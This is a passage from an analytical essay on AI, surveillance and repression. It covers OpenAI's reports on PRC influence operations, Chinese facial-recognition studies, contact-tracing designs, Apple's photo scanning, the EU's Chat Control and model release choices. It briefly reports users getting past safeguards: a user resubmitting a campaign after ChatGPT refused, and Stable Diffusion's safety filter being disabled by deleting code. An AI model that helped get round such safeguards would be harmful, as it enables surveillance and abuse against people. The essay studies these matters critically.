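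A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described in more detail what it judged to be a working operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. From these reports, OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Its methods included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forging documents, and impersonating American officials. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

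OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another group of users who asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The system would automatically collect their harmful posts, download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The report also mentions that Chinese government entities had earlier asked for help with a proposal for an "early warning" system, which would track the travel of people whom the authorities had classed as high-risk and connected with Uyghurs. The Xinjiang platform already did something close to this, so officials seem to have been using a language model to write the paperwork for a familiar kind of system.

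OpenAI sees only part of this activity. It does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it sees only users there who get around the block, and it cannot see an agency running DeepSeek on its own servers unless someone pastes the details into ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, because it competes with Chinese developers and presents its own products as "democratic AI".

But it reports that most of the social media posts it traced in the June 2026 cases drew little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network that attacked Hong Kong's democracy activists, among others, and says that using AI for research gave the network "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability". The February 2026 operation still needed hundreds of people, so it was far from the fully automated state that theorists worry about.

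### Licence plates and contractors in democracies

Police in democracies also search movement records, often with systems bought from private companies. Flock Safety, an American firm, sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record each number plate as text, with the time and place. Software compares the plates with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match. It also stores the plates that match nothing, usually for about a month, and police forces can let one another search their records. Although a single camera shows little more than that a car passed by, police can reconstruct its journey from the records of thousands of connected cameras.

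In 2025 the technology outlet 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Most of the towns that paid for those cameras probably bought them to find stolen cars, so the search is a plausible case of function creep, whatever the reason for it.

In The Intercept's podcast *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable*, recorded in September 2026, 404 Media co-founder Jason Koebler argued that hiring contractors lets the government "sidestep warrant requirements", because the companies do things that officials would need a judge's permission to do. His fellow guest, Sam Biddle of The Intercept, said that a contractor can now buy capabilities once associated with spy agencies. According to the podcast's introduction, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses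 Palantir software to track immigrants. These are the judgments of reporters who have followed the industry closely and dislike much of what they have found. They did not try to measure how such systems affect dissent.

People can object to Flock, which is the important difference from Xinjiang. Biddle described the opposition as spanning the whole political spectrum, and some American cities have ended their contracts with the company. Residents of Xinjiang could not vote out the officials who ran the platform or challenge it before an independent court.

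### Police purchases and unrest in China

Field reports rarely show what would have happened without the technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to find this out for facial recognition in China. They started with about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and selected those with 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition products. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They also took 9,267 events of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports.

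The researchers first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. They compared each quarter's unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings) with the security agencies' purchases there in the next quarter, allowing for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have bought mainly in response to it.

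A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras without either causing the other. The study used the weather to address this problem. On days when people protest in one part of China, thunder or poor visibility in another part affects whether people there protest too. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors of local unrest from combinations of 18 weather measurements with whether another prefecture had unrest. The study then looked only at the part of local unrest that these combinations predicted. The weather doesn't depend on a city's growth or its leaders' ambitions, so if purchases still rise after weather-driven unrest, the unrest probably caused the increase.

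Purchases rose by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate is less certain than it looks, because the procedure divides the data at random and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. The method also assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A storm could, for instance, change a city's budget, but the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income and government revenue.

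Testing whether the purchases work is harder, since police buy most where they expect trouble. The study therefore asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest has less effect where security agencies already own more facial recognition. Let *W* be how favourable conditions are to unrest and *A* be the stock of police AI, both in standard deviations from the average. Leaving out the background controls, the estimate is roughly

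unrest = 0.92*W* − 0.01*A* − 0.23(*W* × *A*)

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual raise unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, unrest rises by 0.68, about a quarter less. In average conditions, the extra AI changes unrest by only 0.01. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest than that it lowers unrest in ordinary times.

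This also fits what happened when police bought cameras. In prefectures with more of both AI and cameras, the weather's effect on unrest fell by more than half, but unrest in average conditions was higher, most likely because places with more unrest buy more equipment. The weather method was meant to avoid this problem, but the stock of AI is not effectively random as the weather is, so something else about the places that buy it could still explain part of the result.

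Beraja and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so a generally modern local government is not enough to explain the pattern. Earlier unrest did not change the effect of the weather, and the result held when they accounted for police hiring.

News reports are a less reliable measure of unrest. If police with better technology also keep more protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest did not. But according to the study, Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, and the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. Only about a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as a threat to boycott something.

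Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Their figures also end before language models became widely available.

### Selling the technology abroad

Police contracts also helped the vendors. In the two years after its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, some of them commercial. Its chance of starting to export tripled, although exports were rare, with only 176 deals among all 7,837 firms. A government that buys facial recognition to control its own people can therefore make its suppliers more competitive abroad.

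*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, compares sales of surveillance AI between countries with sales of other advanced technologies and finds that China was especially strong in surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so the pattern is not explained simply by poorer or friendlier countries buying whatever China sells.

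These purchases tended to coincide with a decline in the buyer's political institutions, but it is unclear which caused the other. A government that already intends to weaken its courts and harass the opposition has a reason to buy surveillance equipment. The study strengthens the replaceability objection, since an autocracy may buy from a Chinese supplier if a designer refuses to sell to it.

### Targeted repression

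Fewer protests could mean that people are more content or that they are more afraid. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, explains why better surveillance might reduce protests by making people more afraid. A ruler who can't tell loyal citizens from dangerous ones has to keep everybody reasonably satisfied, for example with schools and clinics. Surveillance that identifies the dangerous ones lets the ruler arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

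Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 would organise an uprising if they could. The government does not know who they are, so it spends 1,000 units on a clinic that keeps the whole town content. Once it has their names, it can arrest all ten for 200 units (20 each) and close the clinic. The other 990 people then lose the clinic too, although they never opposed the government.

Xu tested the idea on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in counties after they get a system with the change over the same period in counties without one. Counties with surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

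The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If officials installed systems first where they expected trouble, arrests might have risen there anyway. The study also covers digital surveillance in general, much of which does not need AI. Its result still makes the findings on unrest look worse for the public, because a quiet prefecture might also have more prisoners and poorer services.

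### Does digital repression make autocracies last longer?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships around the world using experts' ratings of how much each government censored the internet, shut it down and monitored people online. Governments that did more of this faced a lower risk of protest. They also tended to use more violence, including torture and killing, so digital methods seem to have accompanied physical repression instead of replacing it. *The Digital Dictators*, their essay in *Foreign Affairs* the same year, reported that the dictatorships that survived had used more digital repression, on average, than those that collapsed.

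That comparison covers many countries, but it can't isolate the effect of the technology nearly as well as the Chinese studies can. A rich, well-organised dictatorship can afford better equipment and would probably last longer even without it. A regime that survives also has more years to build up its systems. The ratings cover internet shutdowns and ordinary censorship as well as AI, and they rely on experts, who may judge a government more repressive when they see little protest.

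A longer reign is also different from a permanent one. If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average. Halving that chance to 2.5 per cent doubles the average to 40 years, which could be disastrous for the people living under it, but the regime would still have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a century. To become permanent, a regime would need its yearly chance of falling to drop almost to zero and stay there, and none of these studies measures an effect like that. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without AI.

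### Protests that surveillance did not stop

A recent counterexample began in Xinjiang, where a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed at least ten people on November 24, 2022. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had hindered escape or rescue. Crowds gathered in Urumqi, then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters called for President Xi Jinping to step down. Within two weeks the central government abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy.

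The protests were one likely reason for the change, but the virus was also already spreading out of control and the restrictions were very expensive. Still, one of the most closely watched populations in the world had managed to protest in public. Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests, when they traced participants, reportedly through their phones. This suggests that surveillance deters people less when many are angry about the same thing at once, but helps the state punish individuals afterwards.

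Protesters in Bangladesh removed Sheikh Hasina's government in 2024, although it had bought extensive equipment for monitoring phones and the internet. The government shut down the internet during the student protests that July, and Hasina fled the country on August 5, after the army was unwilling to fire on the crowds. Her monitoring systems could help find protesters, but she still needed soldiers to stop them. The case supports the theorists who think that automating the soldiers as well would be the greater danger.

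Errors also limit what these systems can do, but they often harm innocent people. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after a plate reader matched her car to a stolen vehicle, which was actually a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. A person comparing the two records would have noticed the difference at once, but the officers acted on the alert.

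People have also used AI against the state. In Belarus in 2020, riot police covered their faces while beating protesters, and the developer Andrew Maximov published a video of software that he said could identify them from the parts still visible. In Venezuela, after the disputed election of July 2024, journalists used AI-generated presenters to deliver the news so that the government could not arrest them for appearing on camera.

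Neither tool brought down the government it opposed. The Venezuelan tool mostly offered journalists protection, which is valuable to them but does little to weaken a ruler. Maximov's tool could have made officers more reluctant to obey, because they would have to live among their victims afterwards, but this pressure works only if the state still needs people to carry out beatings.

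## Case comparisons of systems designed to limit their own operators

Chinese police reportedly traced the protesters of November 2022 through their phones, which was possible because the phone networks had kept records. A designer can sometimes prevent such records from being created, or make sure the operator can't read them alone. To do that, the designer has to treat the operator as a possible attacker, even if the operator has every legal right to run the system.

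### Planning for a hostile operator

In threat modelling, security engineers list the assets worth protecting, the people who might attack them, and what each attacker could do. To plan for a hostile operator, they add the system's operator and that operator's likely successors to the list of attackers.

For the city's face matcher, the assets include the parents' photographs, the camera footage, the record of past matches and the search function. The present operator is the police chief and the successor is the next mayor. The designer then asks what each could compute from the data the system holds, and what each could compel other people to hand over or change. With a month of stored footage, the chief could work out where anyone had been during that month. The mayor could order the vendor to alter the software. The designer removes any of these abilities that isn't needed to find missing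 children, and tries to divide each of the others so that nobody holds it alone.

*Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes DP-3T, a Covid-19 contact-tracing system designed to limit its own operators. The attackers it considers range from a curious user to police and intelligence agencies, which can use subpoenas to gain the powers of the health authority or of whoever runs the central server. The team also asked who needed to know each piece of information. Only the patient and the health authority, for instance, need to know about a positive test result. Nobody needs a map of who met whom and when, so the team designed the system never to produce one.

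### What a new ruler could undo

A new ruler can change almost any setting on the first day in office, but can't recover data that the system never collected or has already deleted. The Taliban inherited years of fingerprints and iris scans. If the Afghan systems had deleted everything after 14 days, the Taliban would have inherited only two weeks of data and needed time to collect more. But the systems would then have been useless for paying soldiers, so this protection suits only some purposes.

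Secret sharing protects data that a system has to keep by dividing the key among several people. Suppose the key to an archive is the number 7. A clerk draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, gives three officials the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and burns the drawing. Any two officials can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One official alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and curves that take more points to redraw. The method works only while enough of the officials are willing to refuse, so it doesn't protect the archive from a ruler who appoints all three.

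| Measure | How a new ruler could undo it | What the ruler still could not get |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less data | Order the system to collect more | Anything from before the order |
| Deletion dates | Cancel the deletion | Anything the system has already deleted |
| Processing on users' devices | Order a software update, or seize phones one by one | Anything the phones have already deleted |
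| Divided keys | Replace or threaten enough of the key holders | The archive, while enough of them refuse |
| Access logs | Switch the log off, or ignore it | Nothing |

Some of these measures are much harder to undo than others. An official can quietly stop a server from deleting data, but changing an app on millions of phones is harder to hide because outside researchers can inspect the app. Troncoso and colleagues assumed that the developers would not tamper with the app because people would notice. That assumption is reasonable only if the government fears scandal.

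Access logs are the weakest of the five against a ruler. They deter a junior officer who might look up a former girlfriend, because a supervisor could find out. They restrain the supervisor's superiors only if someone outside those superiors' control receives a copy and can act on it.

### Two designs for contact tracing

In both main contact-tracing designs from 2020, each phone broadcasts random-looking codes over Bluetooth, changes them often, and records the codes of nearby phones. The designs differ in who creates the codes and what an infected person uploads.

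In Singapore's TraceTogether, a central server creates codes from each user's permanent identifier and sends them to that user's phone. An infected person uploads the codes their phone received from other phones. The server identifies the users those codes belong to, so officials can contact them.

In DP-3T the phones create the codes themselves. Each phone has a secret number, or seed, which it replaces daily using the rule

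*SK*ₜ = *H*(*SK*ₜ₋₁)

where *SK*ₜ is the seed for day *t* and *H* is a function that is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. The phone derives the day's codes from the seed, 96 of them if it changes code every 15 minutes. Someone who became contagious on Monday uploads Monday's seed. Every other phone downloads it, computes the codes for Monday and the following days, and checks whether it heard any of them. It can't compute Sunday's codes. The infected person's phone then picks a completely new seed, so nobody can use the old one to follow it. What the infected person has published are the codes their phone *sent*, and these contain nothing about whom they met.

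Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones' operating systems, with a fresh seed every day, and most European apps used it.

Suppose a journalist meets a government official on Tuesday and tests positive on Friday, and a hostile ministry runs the server. Under the central design, her upload includes the time of the meeting and the official's code, which the server can link to him. Each further upload adds to the ministry's record of who meets whom, including people who never tested positive. The ministry could also place a Bluetooth receiver outside an opposition meeting and use the server's keys to identify every user who attended, infected or not. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) makes the same criticism of PEPP-PT, a centralised European proposal, arguing that anyone with the keys could track all registered citizens.

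Under DP-3T, the ministry gets the journalist's seed and nothing about the official. If it had already placed receivers, it could check whether they picked up her codes during her contagious days, and might learn some of the places she went. It could learn nothing from healthy users' codes. Police who seized both phones could probably still show that the two had been near each other in the past 14 days, because one phone stores the codes it received and the other stores the seeds for the codes it sent. However, the police would already have to suspect both people.

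### What the decentralised design gave up

Health officials using DP-3T learned that someone had been exposed only if that person contacted them after an alert. They could not telephone exposed people to make sure they stayed at home, and the app did not show them where infections were clustering. Troncoso and colleagues deliberately left out hotspot detection because it would have required location data. They also chose not to design the system for epidemiological research, partly because Bluetooth contacts don't show who infected whom.

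Infected users also lost some privacy under DP-3T. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objects that the system protects exposed people better than infected people and tells the public too much about those who are infected. Someone with a modified app could record exactly when it received each code, see later which codes came from an infected person, and remember who had been in the room at that time. The centralized design hides those times from other users.

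Troncoso and colleagues offered a stronger version that makes it harder to link an infected person's codes to one another but requires much larger downloads. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases in a day, each phone would have downloaded about 17 megabytes a day, compared with 0.19 for the basic version and about 3 for a compromise close to Apple and Google's system. Larger downloads could therefore give infected people some protection from their neighbours, but no increase in download size would let health officials have the list of contacts while keeping it from a hostile ministry.

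### Singapore's police and the tracing data

Singapore's government had promised to use TraceTogether data only to contain the virus. On January 4, 2021, the minister of state Desmond Tan told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The Criminal Procedure Code let them demand any data, and they had already used this power in a murder case. The programme's privacy statement changed that day, according to the opposition politician Giam in *TraceTogether and police investigations*.

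In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge, told parliament that the app's code was open to public inspection, that the app did not record locations, and that phones stored contacts in encrypted form and deleted them after 25 days. The designers had considered what the operator could compute, but the police could still order someone to hand over the phone under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). Balakrishnan admitted that he had overlooked this power when he vouched for the system: "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

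The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), issued on January 8, acknowledged the government's error and promised a law to limit police access to the data. Parliament passed it in early February. Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) reports that the law allowed police to use the data for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and drug trafficking. Chandran (2021) adds that unauthorised use could lead to jail, but quotes activists who warned that governments can change their minds.

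According to SCMP's *Coronavirus*, ministers would have had to return to parliament to widen police access. This was a small obstacle, because the government's party held 83 of the 93 elected seats and the government had just passed a law within a month of the controversy. But ministers would have had to make any change in public. Singapore retired the programme in 2023 and announced that it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records from the murder case.

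### How far the comparison supports the design

European police could not have obtained the same data from a DP-3T server, because the server never had it. This protection comes from the design and doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. How much abuse the design prevented is much harder to establish, because Singapore and the European countries differ in their courts, policing and politics, and European police might never have sought data from a central database.

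Germany is a closer comparison because it had an app of each kind. The official Corona-Warn-App used Apple and Google's system. A private app called Luca recorded who visited restaurants and other venues, and encrypted each visit so that both the venue and the local health office had to help unlock it. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's fatal fall outside a pub obtained guests' details through Luca, although German law did not allow them to use such data for this. According to Luca's makers, the health office simulated an infection and the pub agreed to unlock the records. Prosecutors later apologised.

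Luca's divided key failed because both holders cooperated. The police had no comparable way to get a guest list from the Corona-Warn-App, because the app held no such list. This is only one case, and not a clean test, since the two apps did different jobs. But it suggests that not having data is a more dependable protection than a law against using it or a key split between two institutions willing to cooperate.

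None of these systems came under a new ruler who wanted to use it for repression. They ran for two or three years under governments that apologised or passed laws when the public complained. The evidence therefore supports only a short-term claim, that design can stop an ordinary government from taking data without permission.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would convert each picture into a short code that resizing doesn't change, and compare that code with a list from child-protection organisations. Encryption would hide the result of each comparison from both the phone's owner and Apple. Each match would give Apple one share of a key, and Apple would need about 30 shares to open the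 matching pictures. An employee would then review them before Apple reported the account.

This design greatly limited what Apple could see, but not what could go on the list. The same procedure would find a protest poster as easily as an image of abuse. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, and a common objection was that governments would demand additions to the list. Two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system said they had come to consider it dangerous for this reason.

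Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and that the design also guarded against them. The list would include only codes that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had each supplied, and every phone would carry the same list, so nobody could single out one user. The employee who checked the matches would also notice any picture that did not show abuse.

These were obstacles for a government acting in secret. To find people who had a banned poster, it would have had to get the poster's code onto two organisations' lists, hope that each suspect had about 30 listed pictures, and persuade an Apple employee to report them. But Apple could have changed any of these conditions in a software update, and a government with enough power over Apple could have ordered the update. Against that kind of government, users would have depended mostly on Apple's promise to refuse. In 2016, when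 the FBI asked for help to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple could argue that the software the FBI wanted did not exist. Apple would have found it harder to make that argument about a scanner already installed on every phone.

Apple postponed its plan to scan iCloud photos for child abuse images in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later gave much the same reason as its critics, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to scanning for others. Child-safety campaigners objected that abuse images on iCloud would go undetected, which is a serious harm to the children in them. Since the scanner was never used, nobody can say whether governments would have extended it to other content.

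When Apple abandoned the plan, it also announced an option to encrypt most iCloud data so that Apple itself could not read it. It stopped offering this protection to new users in Britain in February 2025, after the British government had reportedly used its legal powers to order Apple to provide access.

### The European scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse images and grooming. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the scanning would have had to happen on the user's device, as in Apple's plan.

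The proposal's compulsory scanning requirements have gradually shrunk. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages in November 2023, and that Denmark, then chair of the council of member states, proposed dropping mandatory orders in October 2025. The council adopted a position without compulsory scanning the next month. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who argued that this position would still penalise services that did not scan "voluntarily".

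A temporary rule allowed services to voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until it lapsed on April 3, 2026, after Parliament refused to extend it. In July, more members again voted against the rule than for it, but it returned that month through what *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* describes as a procedural trick. It now runs until April 2028.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by December 1, 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. They had not settled whether voluntary scanning could look for new images and grooming as well as known images, or whether a judge must approve scanning and limit it to particular targets. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* reports that Ireland, which chaired the council, had suggested making voluntary scanning permanent and adding orders aimed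 at individual users or parts of a service. The next round of talks was due on December 8.

More than 600 scientists from 34 countries want scanning restricted to suspects a judicial authority has identified. In their open letter, which TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes, they argue that nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. At 1 per cent, a service that scanned 100 million innocent messages would wrongly flag a million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images online, thinks it would be a mistake to scan only suspects when the problem is so large.

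In the European dispute over message scanning, encryption forced governments that wanted access to argue for it in public for more than four years, and they have so far not obtained it for encrypted messages. Legislators could have required services to scan messages before encrypting them, so the protection depended on law as well as design.

### Assistants that take the user's side

The designers of DP-3T could list the information nobody needed to know because their system had only one purpose. A general AI model has too many uses for such a list. Its operator can delete old conversations, but this doesn't remove the model's ability to write propaganda or sort dissidents' messages. Training a model to refuse such requests is one attempt to limit that ability. Other proposals concern whom an AI system works for or who may approve its use.

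In *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, Kane, Young and colleagues imagine a society called "Informania", where oppressive machine-learning platforms already monitor everyone and steer their behaviour. They propose giving each person an "emancipatory assistant", an AI that pursues that person's interests and opposes the platforms when necessary.

In *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper, Grant (2021) describes what such an assistant would do. It would tell the platforms more about what its user wants, so that someone changing careers isn't offered only jobs like their old one. It would warn the user when a platform's aims conflict with the user's, for example when the user wants a cheaper loan. It would also help the user share more with a spouse than with an employer and suggest a wider range of news.

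These examples mostly involve companies that want customers. The police in Xinjiang did not need to bargain with residents. They treated giving up a smartphone as grounds for suspicion, so they would probably have treated an emancipatory assistant the same way. The assistant would also need its own operator, and it would hold a record of what its user really wants and what they hide from whom. That record would be more revealing than the files most governments have. If a company kept it on its servers, a new ruler could demand it. Keeping it on the user's device would help, as it did with contact tracing.

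Kane and colleagues propose a certification body and audit committees to enforce standards, but a ruler could take those over too. They present a design theory and did not test an assistant on real users. Grant adds that the people who would gain most from such an assistant may not know enough about algorithms to want one.

### A veto over projects

An institution could give somebody the power to stop the transfer of software instead of changing the software itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that universities, funders and conferences should create committees with a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research, but not over the research itself or its publication. Credible evidence of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law would trigger the veto. The committees would have appeal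 procedures and rules against retaliation, and people from the affected communities would have as much say as the technical experts.

A small mathematical model supports the argument. It assumes that responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more organisations share it. With *n* organisations, each with a 95 per cent chance of coordinating, the enforceable share is

0.95ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

For six organisations this is about 13 per cent. A separate formula represents competition, in which restraint costs an organisation funding. With the paper's default values, each organisation settles at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying 13 per cent by 0.15 shows that even perfect ethics paperwork would prevent only about 2 per cent of the harm.

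In the model, a veto is 100 per cent enforceable, and restraint is set at whatever level the veto demands. If that level is 0.8, the veto prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The model therefore assumes that a veto works, so it can't be evidence that one does. It does explain why Sahoo and colleagues expect ethics statements without authority to achieve so little.

Precedents for systems that limit their own operators include nuclear inspections and the boards that approve medical research. The medical boards are the better precedent because they can stop a study before it begins. Nuclear inspectors can report a violation but can't stop a determined government. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

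AI companies have more experience with advisory boards than with binding vetoes. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced plans for such drones anyway, and most of the board resigned. Axon then paused the project, so even advisers without a veto can sometimes put pressure on a company by resigning publicly.

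A veto, like the reviews of dual-use biology, would do little about a hostile successor, because the committee decides before control changes. The city's face matcher was a program for finding missing children, so it would not have met any of the triggers. A hostile government could also replace the committee's members if the committee belonged to a public university. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the danger of capture. A contract could extend a veto beyond the transfer by letting the developer withdraw the system later, but only if the developer still controlled it and a court would enforce the contract.

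### Conditions for simulating a population

Governments may also want AI to predict how people will react to a policy. Researchers can simulate thousands of residents with language models and observe their behavior. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a simulated immigrant population. Officials could use it to learn which services would help immigrants find work and housing, or how to deport them most effectively.

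One proposal sets three conditions for simulating marginalised groups. Policymakers should not treat the simulations as neutral technical results, developers should not simulate a population without its participation, and nobody should use a simulation without accountability. In practice, the affected community would help choose the scenarios and check the results against its own experience. The public record would name whoever made each important decision, someone other than the commissioning body would validate the simulation, and people would have a formal way to contest its use. Developers would also publish reports on how they built the simulation and how others had used it.

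Luo and colleagues presented this as a workshop paper in April 2026 and do not report a trial of the full set of conditions. They think voluntary rules could work because few people build such simulations and governments will adopt them slowly. That is plausible for a planning department that wants public trust, but much less so for a security agency, which could run its simulations in secret.

Participation could even help a hostile operator. Immigrants who corrected a simulation's mistakes about how families respond to a raid would make it more useful for planning both services and raids. The conditions are meant to prevent both error and misuse, but here reducing error would make misuse more effective. Luo and colleagues say that developers who can't properly validate a simulation of a group should leave that group out and record the omission. A developer who feared the next government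 could apply the same rule to a group that the simulation predicts well.

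## Release decisions and the choice between restricting and spreading access

Leaving a group out of a simulation keeps the capability from everybody. With a general AI model, the developer more often has to decide who gets it. Developers who fear thieves, criminals and foreign spies want few holders and tight security, because each extra holder is another place the model can leak from. But those who fear rulers want many holders, so that none of them has a capability the others can't match.

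### A small model of the conflict

The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk. Suppose that *n* organisations each hold a powerful AI model. Each one adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk that an outsider misuses it. The risk that a holder uses it to seize power is 8 per cent if there is only one holder, and 8 per cent divided by *n* if there are more. The total risk, in per cent, is

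*R* = 0.5*n* + 8/*n*

| Holders | Outsider misuse | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

On these figures, the best number of holders is four. The formula treats the two harms as equally bad. If a seizure of power were ten times worse than an outsider's misuse, the best number would be about 13. Good security also makes it safer to spread access, since halving the leakage per holder would raise the best number to about six and cut the total risk at that number to under 3 per cent.

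The most doubtful term is 8/*n*, which assumes that the holders are independent and willing to stop one another. Sixteen agencies that all obey the same president count as one holder in a coup, but a thief still has sixteen places to try. Their total risk would be 16 per cent, higher than in any row of the table. The formula also doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, since the risk can't keep rising once everybody who wants to misuse the model has a copy.

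### Four degrees of openness

The most restrictive option is for a developer to let only its own staff use a model. This gives outsiders the least to attack, but it gives the people who run the company sole access to the model. The next step is to admit partners after checking who they are and what they want the model for. Under monitored public access, anyone can send requests to the model, while the developer runs it on servers it controls, filters the answers and logs the requests. The most open option is to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters).

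*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses "structured access", in which people use a model without receiving its weights. This makes restrictions on the model harder to bypass, because someone who has the weights can often remove the restrictions. For example, in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

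The developer remains the only holder, in the formula's sense, under every option except releasing the weights openly. Even if a hundred partners use the model, the developer can cut them all off, and so can anyone who controls the developer. Releasing the weights openly is also the only option that a developer can't reverse.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell think it is often better to tackle misuse later, by limiting the harm or punishing the offender, because people then know more about what happened. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the developer often can't tell which. They think restricting the capability itself is warranted when later measures are not enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse without much damage to ordinary use.

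In an invented example, a thousand people use a model. Ten of them each do 50 units of harm, and the other 990 each gain 1 unit of benefit. Withholding the model prevents 500 units of harm but loses 990 units of benefit, so it is a mistake. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the harmful uses and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the others prevents 450 units of harm and loses about 50 of benefit, so it is clearly worth having.

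Withholding the model is better than filtering it only when each misuse does more than about 940 units of harm. Above that threshold, the harm from the one misuse in ten that gets past the filter outweighs the extra benefit that filtering preserves. Companies that withhold their strongest hacking tools are in effect claiming that the harm from each misuse would exceed this threshold.

Anderljung and Hazell count surveillance by authoritarian governments as misuse, and their first condition applies well to it, since the courts and police who might punish a ruler often work for that ruler. But they count the downside of a restriction mainly as lost benefits, including the loss of outside scrutiny when researchers can't study a model. They leave out the power a restriction gives to whoever decides who gets access.

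### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, warning that people could use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers had already trained and published a model of similar size.

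According to Anderljung and Hazell, a Harvard student used GPT-2 that year to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly in response, the federal government's comment portal added tests to block automated submissions. These tests apply after a model has been released, and they work whichever model writes the comments.

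### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

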